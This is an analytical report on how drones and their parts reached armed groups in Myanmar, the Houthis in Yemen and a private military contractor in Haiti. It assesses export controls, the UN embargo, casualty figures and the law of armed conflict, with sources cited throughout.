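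Tearline's *Wings of Violence* reports that a third of the military's air and drone strikes in north-central Myanmar targeted civilians, and that no rebel drone strike did. These figures omit civilians whom drones hit by mistake. They also exclude Rakhine State in the west, where investigators blame a resistance army for the worst drone attack on civilians.

None of the resistance drones that ACLED describes needed AI. When a jammer cuts the radio link, they crash, fly home or hover until the battery dies, which suggests that pilots were steering them by hand, without target lock. ACLED writes that the drones "swarmed" in Operation 1027, but this means only that many flew at once. Its only hint of autonomy is in its description of the military's drones, which hover, identify targets and attack, though it doesn't make clear whether software or a pilot identifies the targets.

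### Why drones spread so quickly

Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo attribute the resistance forces' rapid adoption of drones to widely available commercial components, open-source knowledge, informal networks that shared it, and improvised production. Myanmar had all of these before the war or soon after it began.

The new groups had very few rifles and little ammunition. ACLED notes that the ethnic armies often had their own weapons factories, while the newer groups depended on gifts from those armies and on what they could make. Chinese agricultural drones, built to carry heavy loads over fields, were already on sale, and people knew how to fly them. Arnold describes the new groups turning to drones within months, buying aircraft online, bringing them in from China and Thailand, and using 3D printers to help assemble them locally.

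UNIDIR's *Do not try this at home!* (2025), a commentary on improvised weapons worldwide, says such production depends mainly on know-how, and finds that young, technically skilled recruits drove most of it in Myanmar. Many were students who had fled the cities after the protests. A group called Shar Htoo Waw trained other units and supplied them with materials. DVB, a Burmese broadcaster, reported that Federal Wings, a specialist drone unit, offered technical help to any force fighting the coup. UNIDIR also sees the influence of Ukrainian forces in the 3D-printed drones, but it describes this as imitation and does not suggest that Ukrainians came to teach.

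Some of the money for drones came from Burmese people abroad. ACLED lists support from the diaspora among the effects of drone warfare, and Arnold describes how strike videos on social media encouraged donations and imitation. ACLED gives no total, but an agricultural drone cost about $3,000 in 2023, so a modest collection among emigrants could pay for one.

Resistance forces built drones in small workshops, so the military had no single factory to bomb. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that decentralised work encouraged new tactics but also fragmented command, which made large coordinated operations difficult.

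### China's restrictions and the military's recovery

Until Operation 1027, the military relied on jets and a few large Chinese drones. It then copied the resistance's use of agricultural drones, buying 2,000 to 3,000 of them from China in mid-2024. In July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare with Chinese and Russian support.

Myanmar's military also tried to cut off the resistance's supplies. ACLED reports that in September 2024 a deputy minister visiting China asked Beijing to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use items to resistance groups. Arnold dates the Chinese clampdown to November. China also closed some border crossings, and Myanmar's military reportedly ordered the arrest of people who imported or sold such goods.

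An expert told ACLED that an agricultural drone that had cost $3,000 now cost about $6,250. Su Mon Thant reports a far larger increase, from $500 to $6,000, for a drone that a group builds itself, and says that groups could not even buy batteries. The two figures are probably for different aircraft. Inflation and the fall of Myanmar's currency, the kyat, account for part of the rise, and some of it may have come before the clampdown.

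Over the same period the military installed jammers at almost all its major bases, some with a range of up to a kilometre. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to them and went back to fighting on the ground. Better-funded groups such as the Kachin Independence Army could sometimes overcome the jamming. Arnold says the resistance had grown complacent and kept to its old tactics. It had still not adopted fibre-optic drones in 2025, when the much smaller Azawad front began using them.

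The resistance's share of drone strikes fell sharply. In ACLED's figures to mid-2025, the resistance carried out nearly four-fifths of the drone strikes outside battles, counting only those by the resistance and the military. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) lists 55 drone strikes between 1 January and 25 February 2026, 40 by the military and 12 by the People's Defence Forces. The second count uses a different method and lists no strikes by the large ethnic armies fighting the military, so it has probably missed some or grouped them differently. Even so, differences in counting alone can't explain so large a change.

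Nobody can say how much of it was China's doing, because the jammers and the shortages arrived within months of each other and made each other worse. Losing seven drones, for example, is harder to recover from when each replacement costs twice as much.

The resistance still flies drones despite jamming. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) describes attacks on transport helicopters as they unload at isolated garrisons, including an attack in the central region of Magway on 23 June 2026. The tactic may still work because hitting a helicopter on the ground takes only a brief gap in the defences.

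Beijing has since widened the rules. On 19 October 2026 it announced that, from 18 November, exporters would need licences for drones, critical components, software and technology above set technical thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). It is too early to see any effect in Myanmar, which will depend heavily on whether the cheap parts that workshops use fall below the thresholds.

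### Codes, and the units they reach

The National Unity Government (NUG) put its rules in writing early. Its *Directive No. 3/2021*, dated 7 September 2021, told its own forces and local defence groups to pay a reasonable price for civilian property they had to use, and forbade them to torture or kill prisoners. Less than three weeks later, its human rights ministry publicly pleaded with armed groups to avoid harming civilians, citing a code of conduct and rules of engagement already in place. The plea suggests that the NUG was unsure of its chain of command.

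The code that the NUG announced on 22 March 2024 is more exact. Mizzima's *NUG enforces strict military code of conduct for People’s Defence Forces* (2024) reports that all People's Defence Forces must apply IHL and human rights law, use only necessary force and cause as little damage as they can. Commanders are responsible for monitoring and enforcement, and violators face charges under existing law. The Azawad front has not made commitments this specific. In September 2024, on the third anniversary of the NUG's declaration of war, its acting president, Duwa Lashi La, was still urging fighters to follow the code, according to DVB's *People’s Defense Forces urged to follow code of conduct*.

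The code works only if commanders can enforce it. The Lieber Institute describes a central chain of command within the NUG's forces, but Arnold finds that the NUG could not combine small units into larger formations. Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* adds that some independently organised units do not report to any of the older armed groups. There are signs of consolidation. In September 2025, two battalions under the NUG's defence ministry merged in Yinmabin district, which left one fewer commander to supervise.

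It is especially hard to tell which organisation a drone unit belongs to. ACLED associates Federal Wings with the Karen National Union, an old ethnic organisation on the Thai border, while The Diplomat (2025) describes it as a coalition under the People's Defence Force umbrella. If one of its drones hit a clinic, an investigator would first have to work out whose rules applied. MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Military News Updates* (2025) reports that the Karen National Union has issued a directive with eight rules for commanders, soldiers and civilian staff, and a warning that violators will face its procedures.

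The Chin National Front, from the mountains near India, signed a Deed of Commitment with Geneva Call. According to an article in the ICRC's casebook, the deed commits signatories to prevent sexual violence in the areas they control and to help others reach victims. The front's armed wing now has a dedicated drone unit, which *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) cites as an example of groups adapting commercial aircraft. The deed does not cover what a drone pilot may attack, so it is not evidence of lawful drone use, though Geneva Call's monitoring may well restrain the front's fighters on the ground.

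### Civilians at the Naf River and in Muse

On 5 August 2024 thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, gathered on the bank of the Naf River in Rakhine State, hoping to cross into Bangladesh. They were fleeing fighting between the military and the Arakan Army, one of the three groups behind Operation 1027. Drones and mortar fire hit the crowd. Fortify Rights (2024), an advocacy group, says the Arakan Army killed more than a hundred people over two days, including dozens whom its soldiers shot on 6 August. *Rohingya Statement on Naf River Massacre* (2024), issued by Rohingya organisations, estimates that at least 200 people died on the first day, most of them women and children.

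Both armies were fighting in the area, so attributing the attack requires care. Fortify Rights interviewed 23 Rohingya eyewitnesses and examined video and photographs, and The Diplomat's *Rakhine Armed Group Responsible for Rohingya Massacre, Rights Organization Says* (2024) found Fortify Rights' case convincing. DW reports that some fighters were among those fleeing, but their presence would not make the crowd a lawful target. Even an attack aimed only at the fighters would have had to be proportionate, and it is hard to see how mortar fire at a packed riverbank could have been.

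On 21 August the Arakan Army denied the Naf River killings, saying that no evidence linked it to them, DVB reported. In a letter dated the day of the attack, it had told Human Rights Watch, which was asking about earlier events, that it did "not condone or engage in unlawful attacks" on civilians. The UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar asked it to let international investigators into its territory. If the Arakan Army is confident of its denial, it has good reason to agree. The NUG's code does not bind the Arakan Army, since it covers the People's Defence Forces and the Arakan Army takes no orders from the NUG.

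Other evidence makes the denial harder to believe. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2026) documents an earlier massacre, on 2 May 2024, when Arakan Army fighters shot at unarmed Rohingya villagers in Hoyyar Siri, and puts the dead in the hundreds. The fighters used guns, not drones, and details began to emerge only more than a year later, after survivors had escaped abroad. Civilian deaths caused by drone strikes could stay hidden for a similar time in places that an armed group controls.

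On 22 November 2023 a military jammer cut the link to a resistance drone carrying a bomb. The drone crashed into the Zeyya Mingala Monastery in Muse, a town on the Chinese border, destroying the monastery and injuring a novice monk. Su Mon Thant reports that jammed drones have repeatedly crashed in residential areas and killed civilians, and that this is one reason resistance groups now use drones less.

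The pilot in Muse may have had a lawful target, and the military chose to switch on the jammer. But once jammers were common, a pilot could foresee that a bomb flown over houses might fall on them. Precautions then include choosing another route or not flying at all. Flying less for that reason is some evidence of restraint, though jamming and high prices were also reasons to fly less. ACLED's account of the crash mentions no inquiry by the group that flew the drone. The NUG could show that its code works by publishing the unit, the charge and the outcome in cases like this.

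### What a control on finished weapons misses

Arms export rules apply when a weapon crosses a border. In Myanmar, drones often crossed the border as farm machines or boxes of parts, and workshops inside the country then turned them into weapons. The sellers might not have exported anything listed as a weapon under arms controls, and the workshops were in territory where no licensing authority could inspect them.

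Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo see this as a challenge to existing arms-control frameworks. UNIDIR's commentary suggests acting before weapons are built, by controlling access to dual-use parts, registering 3D printers or using software that detects weapon designs, and monitoring online instructions more closely. It also calls for governments to identify the people and online communities that spread the skills. It concludes that no single measure will be enough and that a new treaty may not be needed. It recommends building on existing measures such as Security Council Resolution 2370, which aims to keep weapons, including small arms, improvised explosives and drones, from terrorists. Because the NUG calls the military terrorist, how such a rule applies in this war depends on whose use of the label other states accept.

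Myanmar's experience since 2024 does not fit well with UNIDIR's emphasis on knowledge. The resistance kept its trainers, its designs and several years of practice, but its drone use still fell when aircraft became expensive and jammers brought more of them down. That is an argument for controlling parts, at least where one country makes most of them and shares a long border with the country at war. Controlling parts would be much harder for a country that is one supplier among many.

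Controls on parts also restrict supply regardless of who obeys the law. China's clampdown made parts harder to get for units under the NUG's code and for everyone else who depended on the same suppliers. By Arnold's figures, the military's air strikes on civilian communities had killed more than 4,000 people, yet it kept its access to Chinese drones and technical help. Aung Thura's *'Made in China'* (2025) describes Chinese-made drones in use on several fronts. The Chinese government denies selling them to the military directly.

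## The Houthis: what export controls and an arms embargo achieved

Since 2015, the United Nations has required all its members to cut off arms to Ansar Allah, the Yemeni movement usually called the Houthis after the family that leads it. This is a broader effort than in Myanmar, where one neighbour cut supplies to one side of the war. Foreign navies have also boarded smugglers' boats, and the United States has blacklisted suppliers. The Houthis seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014, and now collect taxes, run ministries and control the telephone network across most of the north-west.

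The Houthis have faced supply controls for longer than most armed groups, and have gained more firepower than most in that time. By October 2026 they were at war with Saudi Arabia, and their strikes on Riyadh's international airport had killed at least 18 people in about a week, according to *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with more Chinese supplies* (Metz, 2026).

### Iranian designs, Chinese parts and local assembly

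The Houthis started with Soviet-era and North Korean weapons taken from Yemen's army. They now have ballistic and cruise missiles, drones, anti-ship missiles, unmanned boats and air defences, according to *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile* (Abdelrahman, 2026). Iran has been an important source of blueprints and components. TRENDS MENA reports that Tehran admits to supporting the group politically but denies helping it obtain arms.

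The best evidence about the Houthis' supply comes from two bodies that examine captured goods. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen monitors sanctions for the Security Council. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, documents weapons in war zones and traces their parts. In *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020), Conflict Armament Research compared two families of Houthi drone and mapped where their key components had turned up in the region. It found that the Houthis could make some components themselves but bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad. An earlier Panel report similarly found that they assembled most of their drones, explosive boats and short-range rockets at home, from engines and electronics that came through intermediaries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

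A newer investigation, Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, covers more than 800 missile and drone parts seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. It found that the supply of Iranian-origin materiel was continuing and that missiles relied on multipurpose components. Investigators also studied the coded labels on the parts (AlTaher, 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*). The Jerusalem Post reports that parts from a single seizure in June 2025 belonged to at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile, and that some electronics had been made within the previous two years. The supply network was therefore still buying new components a decade after the embargo began.

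The table lists some of the better-documented seizures. The first row comes from The Iran Primer's *Houthi Explainer*, the last from Metz, and the others from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025).

| Date | Who seized it | What they found | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | US forces, in two boardings | Propulsion, guidance and warheads for missiles; parts for unmanned boats and underwater vehicles | Iran |
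| November 2024 | Yemeni authorities | 10 ship-tracking receivers, 5 spectrum analysers, 10 voltage converters | Container from China |
| January 2025 | Yemeni customs | 5 drone engines, 5 flight controllers, 10 walkie-talkies | Shipped from China |
| May 2025 | UN inspectors in Djibouti | Drones, full kits, antennas and navigation modules, in two of four containers | Containers from China |
| June 2025 | Yemeni government forces | More than 750 tons of ammunition and hardware, including anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles | Boat from Djibouti; weapons resembled Iranian models |
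| July 2025 | Yemeni customs at Aden | 1 thermal camera, cartons of sensor connectors, rolls of carbon fibre | Shipped from Shanghai |
| July 2026 (announced) | Yemeni authorities | Fins, rocket-motor parts and heat-shield material for a missile, in two shipments | Shipped from China |

According to UN reports that Metz cites, the largest share of seized shipments bound for the Houthis was loaded in China. The parts may have been made elsewhere, though, and the shipments alone don't show that the Chinese authorities knew about them. The June 2025 cargo is easier to interpret because it included manuals in Farsi and DNA kits from the Iranian police, which are hard to reconcile with Tehran's denial.

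Smugglers also use land routes. The UN Panel of Experts says border crossings are reportedly the main routes, and names two between Oman and Yemen. Omani officials told the Panel that they guard the border with patrols, cameras and X-ray machines, and had opened their own investigations.

How much the Houthis can make without help is disputed, partly because they like to call their weapons home-made. They said locally built systems had shot down at least seven American Reaper drones in 2025. Toomey (2025) doubts this because the June seizure included Iranian surface-to-air missiles. In 2024 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had found that the group could not make most of its systems without outside help (*Letter dated 11 October 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Yemen*, 2024).

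*From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, published by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, finds that the Houthis can build a large part of some systems from imported components, but cannot yet manufacture highly complex weapons and still rely on Iran for technology and many critical items. Outside experts told Metz that these items include navigation and control systems for guided missiles.

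The two shipments announced in July 2026 suggest that the group wants to reduce that dependence. According to Conflict Armament Research, their contents would fit a version of Iran's Kheibar Shekan, a precision-guided missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. The organisation's analyst Fabian Hinz said that making the parts would have required the missile's design information, and that the parts did not have a wide range of civilian uses. Somebody had apparently shared Iranian designs with manufacturers or buyers in China.

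### What guides the weapons

Long-range attack drones usually fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, which requires satellite navigation and ordinary flight stabilisation but no AI. The seized flight controllers and navigation modules fit that use. A thermal camera could feed target-recognition software, but it could equally show a picture to a human operator, so finding one in a container is weak evidence of AI. There is much better evidence of how the Houthis obtain parts than of what software they run.

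Ships are harder targets than buildings because they move. The receivers in the November 2024 container pick up the position signals that merchant ships broadcast to avoid collisions. The UN Panel of Experts considers such equipment particularly important for attacks on ships. Attackers who have these signals and small boats nearby can find a tanker without satellite images or AI.

The claim about satellite imagery rests on an American accusation. In April 2025 the US State Department said Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, was directly supporting Houthi attacks on US interests. Officials had said its images helped the group target American warships and merchant vessels. The company denied dealing with the Houthis, and the department did not release the images or an order for them. Such images would be most useful for attacking fixed targets such as airports, or for checking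 damage after a strike. They would be less useful against a moving ship unless they arrived very quickly.

### The Security Council embargo

In April 2015, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2216, which requires every state to prevent the supply of arms and related materiel to listed Houthi leaders and those acting for them. The ban also covers spare parts, training and technical assistance. In February 2022, Resolution 2624 extended it to the Houthis as a group. The embargo has no end date, unlike the asset freeze and travel ban, which the Council renews each year (Security Council Report, *Yemen*, 2025).

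The UN has no force to carry out the embargo. Each state must police its own territory, nationals, ships and aircraft, and should inspect cargo bound for Yemen in its ports if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A UN inspection mission in Djibouti checks ships heading for Houthi-held ports, but smugglers' boats do not report to it. The resolution does not authorise inspections on the high seas. To board a boat there, a navy normally needs the consent of the state whose flag the boat flies, unless the boat has no nationality. The 2025 UN Panel of Experts wanted the Council to fill this gap.

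The Panel's experts began work three and a half months late, and the Panel had no arms expert when it wrote its 2025 report. It sent 87 official letters to governments, companies and organisations, and was still waiting for 55 replies when it closed its inquiries. It could not enter Houthi territory, and it complained that states were not following the procedures in Resolution 2216 or sharing information in time.

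Governments have disagreed about whether the embargo covers ordinary commercial parts. The resolution bans materiel for the Houthis but does not list engines or circuit boards. At a Council meeting in July 2026, the American delegate argued that the ban already includes the components, technology and dual-use items used in the group's missile, drone and surveillance programmes, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, selling a model-aircraft engine is lawful if the buyer is a hobbyist but not if the engine is for a Houthi drone. That fits the purpose of the embargo, but customs officers have to know who the buyer is to enforce it.

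Efforts to clarify the rule moved slowly. In November 2025 the Council renewed the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Africanews' *UN Security Council adopts draft resolution extending Yemen sanctions for another year* (2025) reports that China objected to "arbitrary" interceptions at sea. Earlier proposals would have tightened control of dual-use components and added powers to intercept ships. The Council instead asked the Panel to study dual-use components. France regretted that the final text was less ambitious, according to a United Nations summary.

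*تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), by the Yemeni news agency وكالة خبر للأنباء, summarises a Panel report that became public in the autumn of 2026. The Houthis have been building up local production since 2018–2019, using motors, batteries, sensors, navigation receivers and flight controllers from the civilian market. Customs codes are often too broad to distinguish between technical grades of a product. The experts compared Yemen's recorded imports in 2014 and 2024 for warning signs, but cautioned that a change in trade does not prove military use. They asked states to work more closely with manufacturers while keeping civilian and humanitarian goods moving.

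On 12 November 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2837, this time unanimously. It renewed the asset freeze and travel ban for a year, reaffirmed the embargo and asked the Secretary-General to enlarge the Panel from four members to six (Xinhua, *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions*, 2026). It also sought to cut off the dual-use components and chemicals that the Houthis use in drones and missiles (Kossaify, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*, 2026).

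Libnanews' *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer* (2026) reports that the controls on components still need further definition before January 2027. المنتصف نت, an outlet hostile to the Houthis, cites a television correspondent in *الكشف عن قائمة بريطانية بالمواد المحظورة على مليشيا الحوثي ستعلن في يناير* (2026) as saying that a British list of goods barred to the group is due on 11 January. The list will bind only British exporters unless the UN Security Council makes it mandatory for every state, so its effect will depend on which legal force it has.

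### Controls on goods, and controls on buyers

Other controls existed before the war or developed alongside the embargo. Most are based on the technical description of the goods.

| Control | What it covers | Who enforces it | Small engines and flight controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km, most strictly those that can also carry 500 kg; listed parts and technology | 35 member states, through their own licences | Many ordinary models fall below the thresholds |
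| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including drones that can fly out of sight for an hour, or for half an hour in strong gusts | 42 member states, through their own licences | Small piston engines usually fall outside |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Major conventional arms and small arms; parts in a form that makes it possible to assemble such arms | States that have joined the treaty | Separate sales of commercial parts usually fall outside |
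| US listings | Dealings with named people, companies and groups | US Treasury and Commerce departments | Even simple parts can be covered if a listed party is involved |
| China's drone rules | Drones, parts and technology above set technical levels; other civilian drones if the exporter knows or should know of a military use | Chinese commerce ministry and customs | Depends on the thresholds and on what the exporter knows |

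The missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement are political understandings, not treaties. Members agree on common lists of controlled goods, write them into national law and decide on licences themselves. The two arrangements have no inspectors, and China and Iran are not members of either. But China has promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines and has its own list of controlled missile goods.

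Many drone parts fall below the thresholds because the drafters wanted to control equipment with military performance without requiring a licence for every model aircraft. A complete Houthi drone that can fly 1,500 kilometres is well above the missile regime's range limit, but its engine, battery and flight controller may each be ordinary. As in Myanmar, local workshops turn the parts into a weapon only after the parts have crossed the border. Thresholds low enough to cover every part would also cover those used by farmers, surveyors and hobbyists.

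The rocket-motor parts announced in July 2026 are a different problem, because governments wrote the missile lists to control goods such as parts for a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres. If the parts left China without a licence, enforcement failed. Lower thresholds would not have stopped them, but inspections or better information about the exporter might have.

Unlike the two regimes, the Arms Trade Treaty is binding. Article 6 forbids members to authorise transfers that would break a Security Council arms embargo. Article 11 requires exporting states to assess the risk of diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the authorised user, and to consider measures to reduce it. A member that detects diversion must take appropriate steps, such as warning other states or investigating. China joined in 2020, but Iran and the United States are not parties. The treaty's secretariat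 collects reports, but no treaty body can punish a member, and the diversion rules help little when the goods were never covered by an arms licence.

American listings restrict trade with named buyers and sellers. The Treasury can freeze a supplier's assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it, and foreign banks may avoid it for fear of penalties. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, and some foreign goods made with American technology, to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Listings can therefore cover a five-dollar chip that falls below every technical threshold for export controls. But investigators must first identify the company, and a purchasing network can then look for another.

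The clearest effect so far has been financial. In March 2025 the United States listed the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation. Officials at the central bank in Aden, which the recognised government runs, told the UN Panel of Experts that this was why several banks planned to move from Sana'a to Aden. The Panel also thinks the listing probably explains why, in April 2025, the Houthis stopped collecting fees from aircraft crossing their airspace. Both changes make it harder for the Houthis to pay foreign suppliers, though neither stops them from flying drones.

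China's rules matter most for commercial parts because so many of the cargoes start there. Since September 2023 its exporters have had to consider the end use of even unlisted civilian drones, and the wider licensing rules announced in October 2026 now apply as well. At the July meeting the United States linked China to the Houthis' dual-use supplies, and Beijing denied it, according to the United Nations. China also has its own reasons to act, since it buys oil from Saudi Arabia, is the kingdom's largest trading partner and has condemned Houthi attacks on Saudi airports. The rules' effect will depend on whether Chinese customs officers look for parts bound for Yemen as readily as they stopped goods for Myanmar's resistance.

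### Did the controls work?

Seizures have risen at least partly because ships changed ports, according to the 2025 UN Panel of Experts, so the rise does not necessarily show better enforcement. After American and Israeli air strikes damaged the Houthi-held port of Hudaydah, ships diverted to Aden, where the government could search them. Aden received 265 vessels in the first half of 2025, up from 187 a year earlier. The shippers of the cargo seized in July 2025 had not tried to conceal it because they had expected to unload at Hudaydah, which suggests that similar cargoes had been arriving there for some time without difficulty. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) concludes that sanctions have been relatively ineffective at stopping the purchases behind attacks on shipping.

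The group's later capability supports that view. The Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, according to XCEPT, a research programme on conflict. They could still launch both after heavy American and Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records that they paused attacks on Israel after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 and resumed them on 28 March 2026. By the autumn they were firing manoeuvrable warheads at Saudi Arabia. The Century Foundation finds that intercepting shipments reduces the flow only temporarily.

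Defenders of controls reply that the results should be judged against what the Houthis would have had if nobody had interfered. The 750 tons seized in June 2025 never reached them. The make-up of the cargoes has also changed. EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* cites a Century Foundation database in which more than 80 per cent of the goods seized on their way to the group in 2024 and 2025 were materials for producing weapons. Hinz considers missiles like the Kheibar Shekan very difficult to smuggle whole. A group that has to import parts also needs workshops, engineers and time, and one missing item can delay production by months.

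This reply is plausible but hard to prove. The Houthis may have wanted local production anyway, because it makes them less dependent on Iran. An analyst told Metz that they were diversifying while Iran was under blockade, and a naval blockade is very different from an export licence. Seized goods are also an unreliable sample of everything that was sent. A record of the prices Houthi buyers pay, like the one for agricultural drones in Myanmar, would be better evidence of whether controls raise costs.

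The controls have probably delayed the most complex weapons but done little to limit drones. The Houthis still depend on Iran for missile guidance, which has few suppliers and a limited civilian market, but thousands of sellers offer drone motors and flight controllers. The embargo seems to have worked best when combined with a stronger measure, such as control of a port, a navy willing to board boats, or pressure on banks that feared losing access to dollars.

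Skills are also spreading from Yemen, and controls on parts entering the country do not stop instructors from leaving it. The UN Panel of Experts reviewed the confession of a Somali man who said he had arranged for nearly 400 compatriots to receive military and ideological training in Houthi areas. Other sources told the Panel that the Houthis had taught members of al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate in Somalia, about drones and explosive devices. Al-Shabaab could so far use drones only for surveillance but was trying to develop the ability to attack with them. Confessions and accounts from unnamed officials are weaker evidence than seized parts, but Somali forces have also seized drones and explosives coming from Yemen.

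### The notices to shipping companies

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. In early 2024 they set up the Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center in Sana'a, which writes to shipowners, managers and insurers. Its notices, which read like those of a government department, announce "sanctions", ban categories of ship from the Red Sea and nearby waters, and present other ships as free to pass. The bans first applied to ships with Israeli, American or British flags or owners. The Houthis later added companies whose vessels called at Israeli ports.

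The notices changed with the war in Gaza. When a ceasefire began in January 2025, the centre told the industry that its measures would apply only to wholly Israeli-owned or Israeli-flagged ships, and warned that it would restore its other measures if the United States or Britain attacked Yemen. On 11 March, after Israel kept the crossings into Gaza closed, the Houthis again banned Israeli ships from the Arabian Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Red Sea and the Bab al-Mandab strait. The UN Panel of Experts also verified recordings of two radio warnings. In May the Houthis told the container ship *Dark Ocean* not to enter Aden, and it diverted to Djibouti. In June the *Kota Naluri* ignored a similar warning and unloaded as planned.

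The Houthis use these notices to present force at sea as the enforcement of published rules, which amounts to a claim of compliance. The claim fails because their rules allow attacks on ships that are not lawful targets. A merchant ship is a civilian object, and it becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Having an Israeli shareholder does not meet that test, and neither does having a sister ship that once docked at Haifa. Giving notice does not make such a ship a lawful target, because warnings are a precaution that an attacker owes to civilians near a target that is already lawful.

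The Houthis' best argument comes from the law of naval warfare, which lets a state at war interfere with trade that supports its enemy. Under the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of that law by legal experts, a warship may stop and search a neutral merchant vessel if it has reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, that the vessel carries contraband. It may attack the vessel only in narrow cases, such as when the vessel clearly refuses to stop after a warning. The manual was written for wars between states, and it is doubtful that an armed group has these powers at all. Even if it did, banning ships because of who owns them would go far beyond those powers.

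In early July 2025 the Houthis attacked and sank two Greek-managed cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. The attacks killed and injured several people, and the Houthis detained ten crew members. The UN Panel of Experts cites both attacks as violations of international humanitarian law. Its total for attacks on merchant vessels is unclear. In one passage it reports at least 25 in the year to July 2025, but in another it reports that only nine of the 25 attacks were directed against such vessels.

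The Houthis also held the 25 crew members of another ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, from November 2023 until January 2025, and coordinated their release with Hamas's release of hostages under the Gaza ceasefire. Common Article 3 forbids hostage-taking, which means holding people under threat to make someone else act. The timing of the release is strong evidence that the Houthis had used the crew as bargaining chips, which no category in a shipping notice could justify.

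## Vectus Global in Haiti: a private military company with a government licence

Vectus Global is a private military company that flies explosive drones against criminal gangs in Haiti. Haiti's transitional government hired it in 2025, and the US State Department licensed it to export defence services. Unlike the shipping notices in which the Houthis gave themselves permission to attack ships, the contract and the licence have legal force, but neither can make a particular strike lawful.

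Erik Prince, who runs Vectus, is a former US Navy SEAL and was chief executive of the security company Blackwater until its sale in 2010. In 2007 Blackwater guards opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. American courts convicted four of the guards, and President Donald Trump later pardoned them.

### The Task Force and its contractors

The Haitian government was short of people who could fight. Henry Wooster, then the top US diplomat in the country, told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that the gangs had about 12,000 armed members, of whom some 3,000 posed the greatest threat. The national police officially had about 6,000 officers, but 400 or fewer did most of the fighting, the Miami Herald reported.

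On 1 March 2025 Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé announced on X that a new "Task Force" was operating in lower Delmas, a district of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Lower Delmas was the stronghold of Jimmy Chérizier, the gang leader known as Barbecue. According to Amnesty International's *Haití* (2026), press reports soon identified the operation as Haiti's first armed drone attack and weeks later named Vectus as the government's contractor.

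The Task Force combines nearly 200 foreign contractors with some Haitian police officers. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) cites a source who says the unit's members stay out of sight and spend most of their time in a closed hotel in the city centre. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the Task Force is outside the normal oversight of the national police. That oversight is weak, but in early 2026 the police inspectorate was helping to investigate a kidnapping ring that allegedly included five officers. The UN human rights office found that Vectus carried out some operations jointly with Haitian forces and others alone, which makes it hard to describe the company as support staff.

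Reports conflict on how long the contract runs. IntelliNews gives one year, while SOFX's *Erik Prince’s Security Firm to Deploy Hundreds to Haiti Under 10-Year Deal* (2025) gives ten. The figures may describe different parts of the arrangement. Ackerson notes in *Haiti’s Vectus Gamble* that Prince has said Vectus will also design and run a customs programme once the country is secure. That job could last much longer than the fighting. If the one-year figure is right, the government must have extended or replaced the contract, because the company was still at work in the autumn of 2026.

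### Human pilots and no documented AI

The drones in Haiti are quadcopters carrying explosives. Il Post reports that human pilots fly them as FPV drones until the explosives detonate. This requires only flight stabilisation on the scale of AI use set out earlier. Neither Il Post nor Amnesty International reports target lock, target recognition or any other AI in the company's operations.

The 2026 study by the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, is about technology and mercenaries (A/HRC/63/31). In Haiti, it may be more useful to ask how the Task Force decides whom to attack. A contractor could use software to sort surveillance pictures or draw up a list of targets, and video of a strike would not show this. Amnesty International wants the government to publish its criteria for selecting targets and the chain of command, which would help to show how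 these decisions are made.

### How many people the strikes have killed

Human Rights Watch (2026) published the most widely quoted figures on 10 March. It counted 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. They killed at least 1,243 people, including 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, and injured 738. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces the main findings.

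The researchers took their totals from the records of organisations working in Haiti and closely checked a handful of attacks themselves. They interviewed doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders, according to Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). They also analysed seven videos of drones in action and confirmed that four came from Port-au-Prince, The Republic reported.

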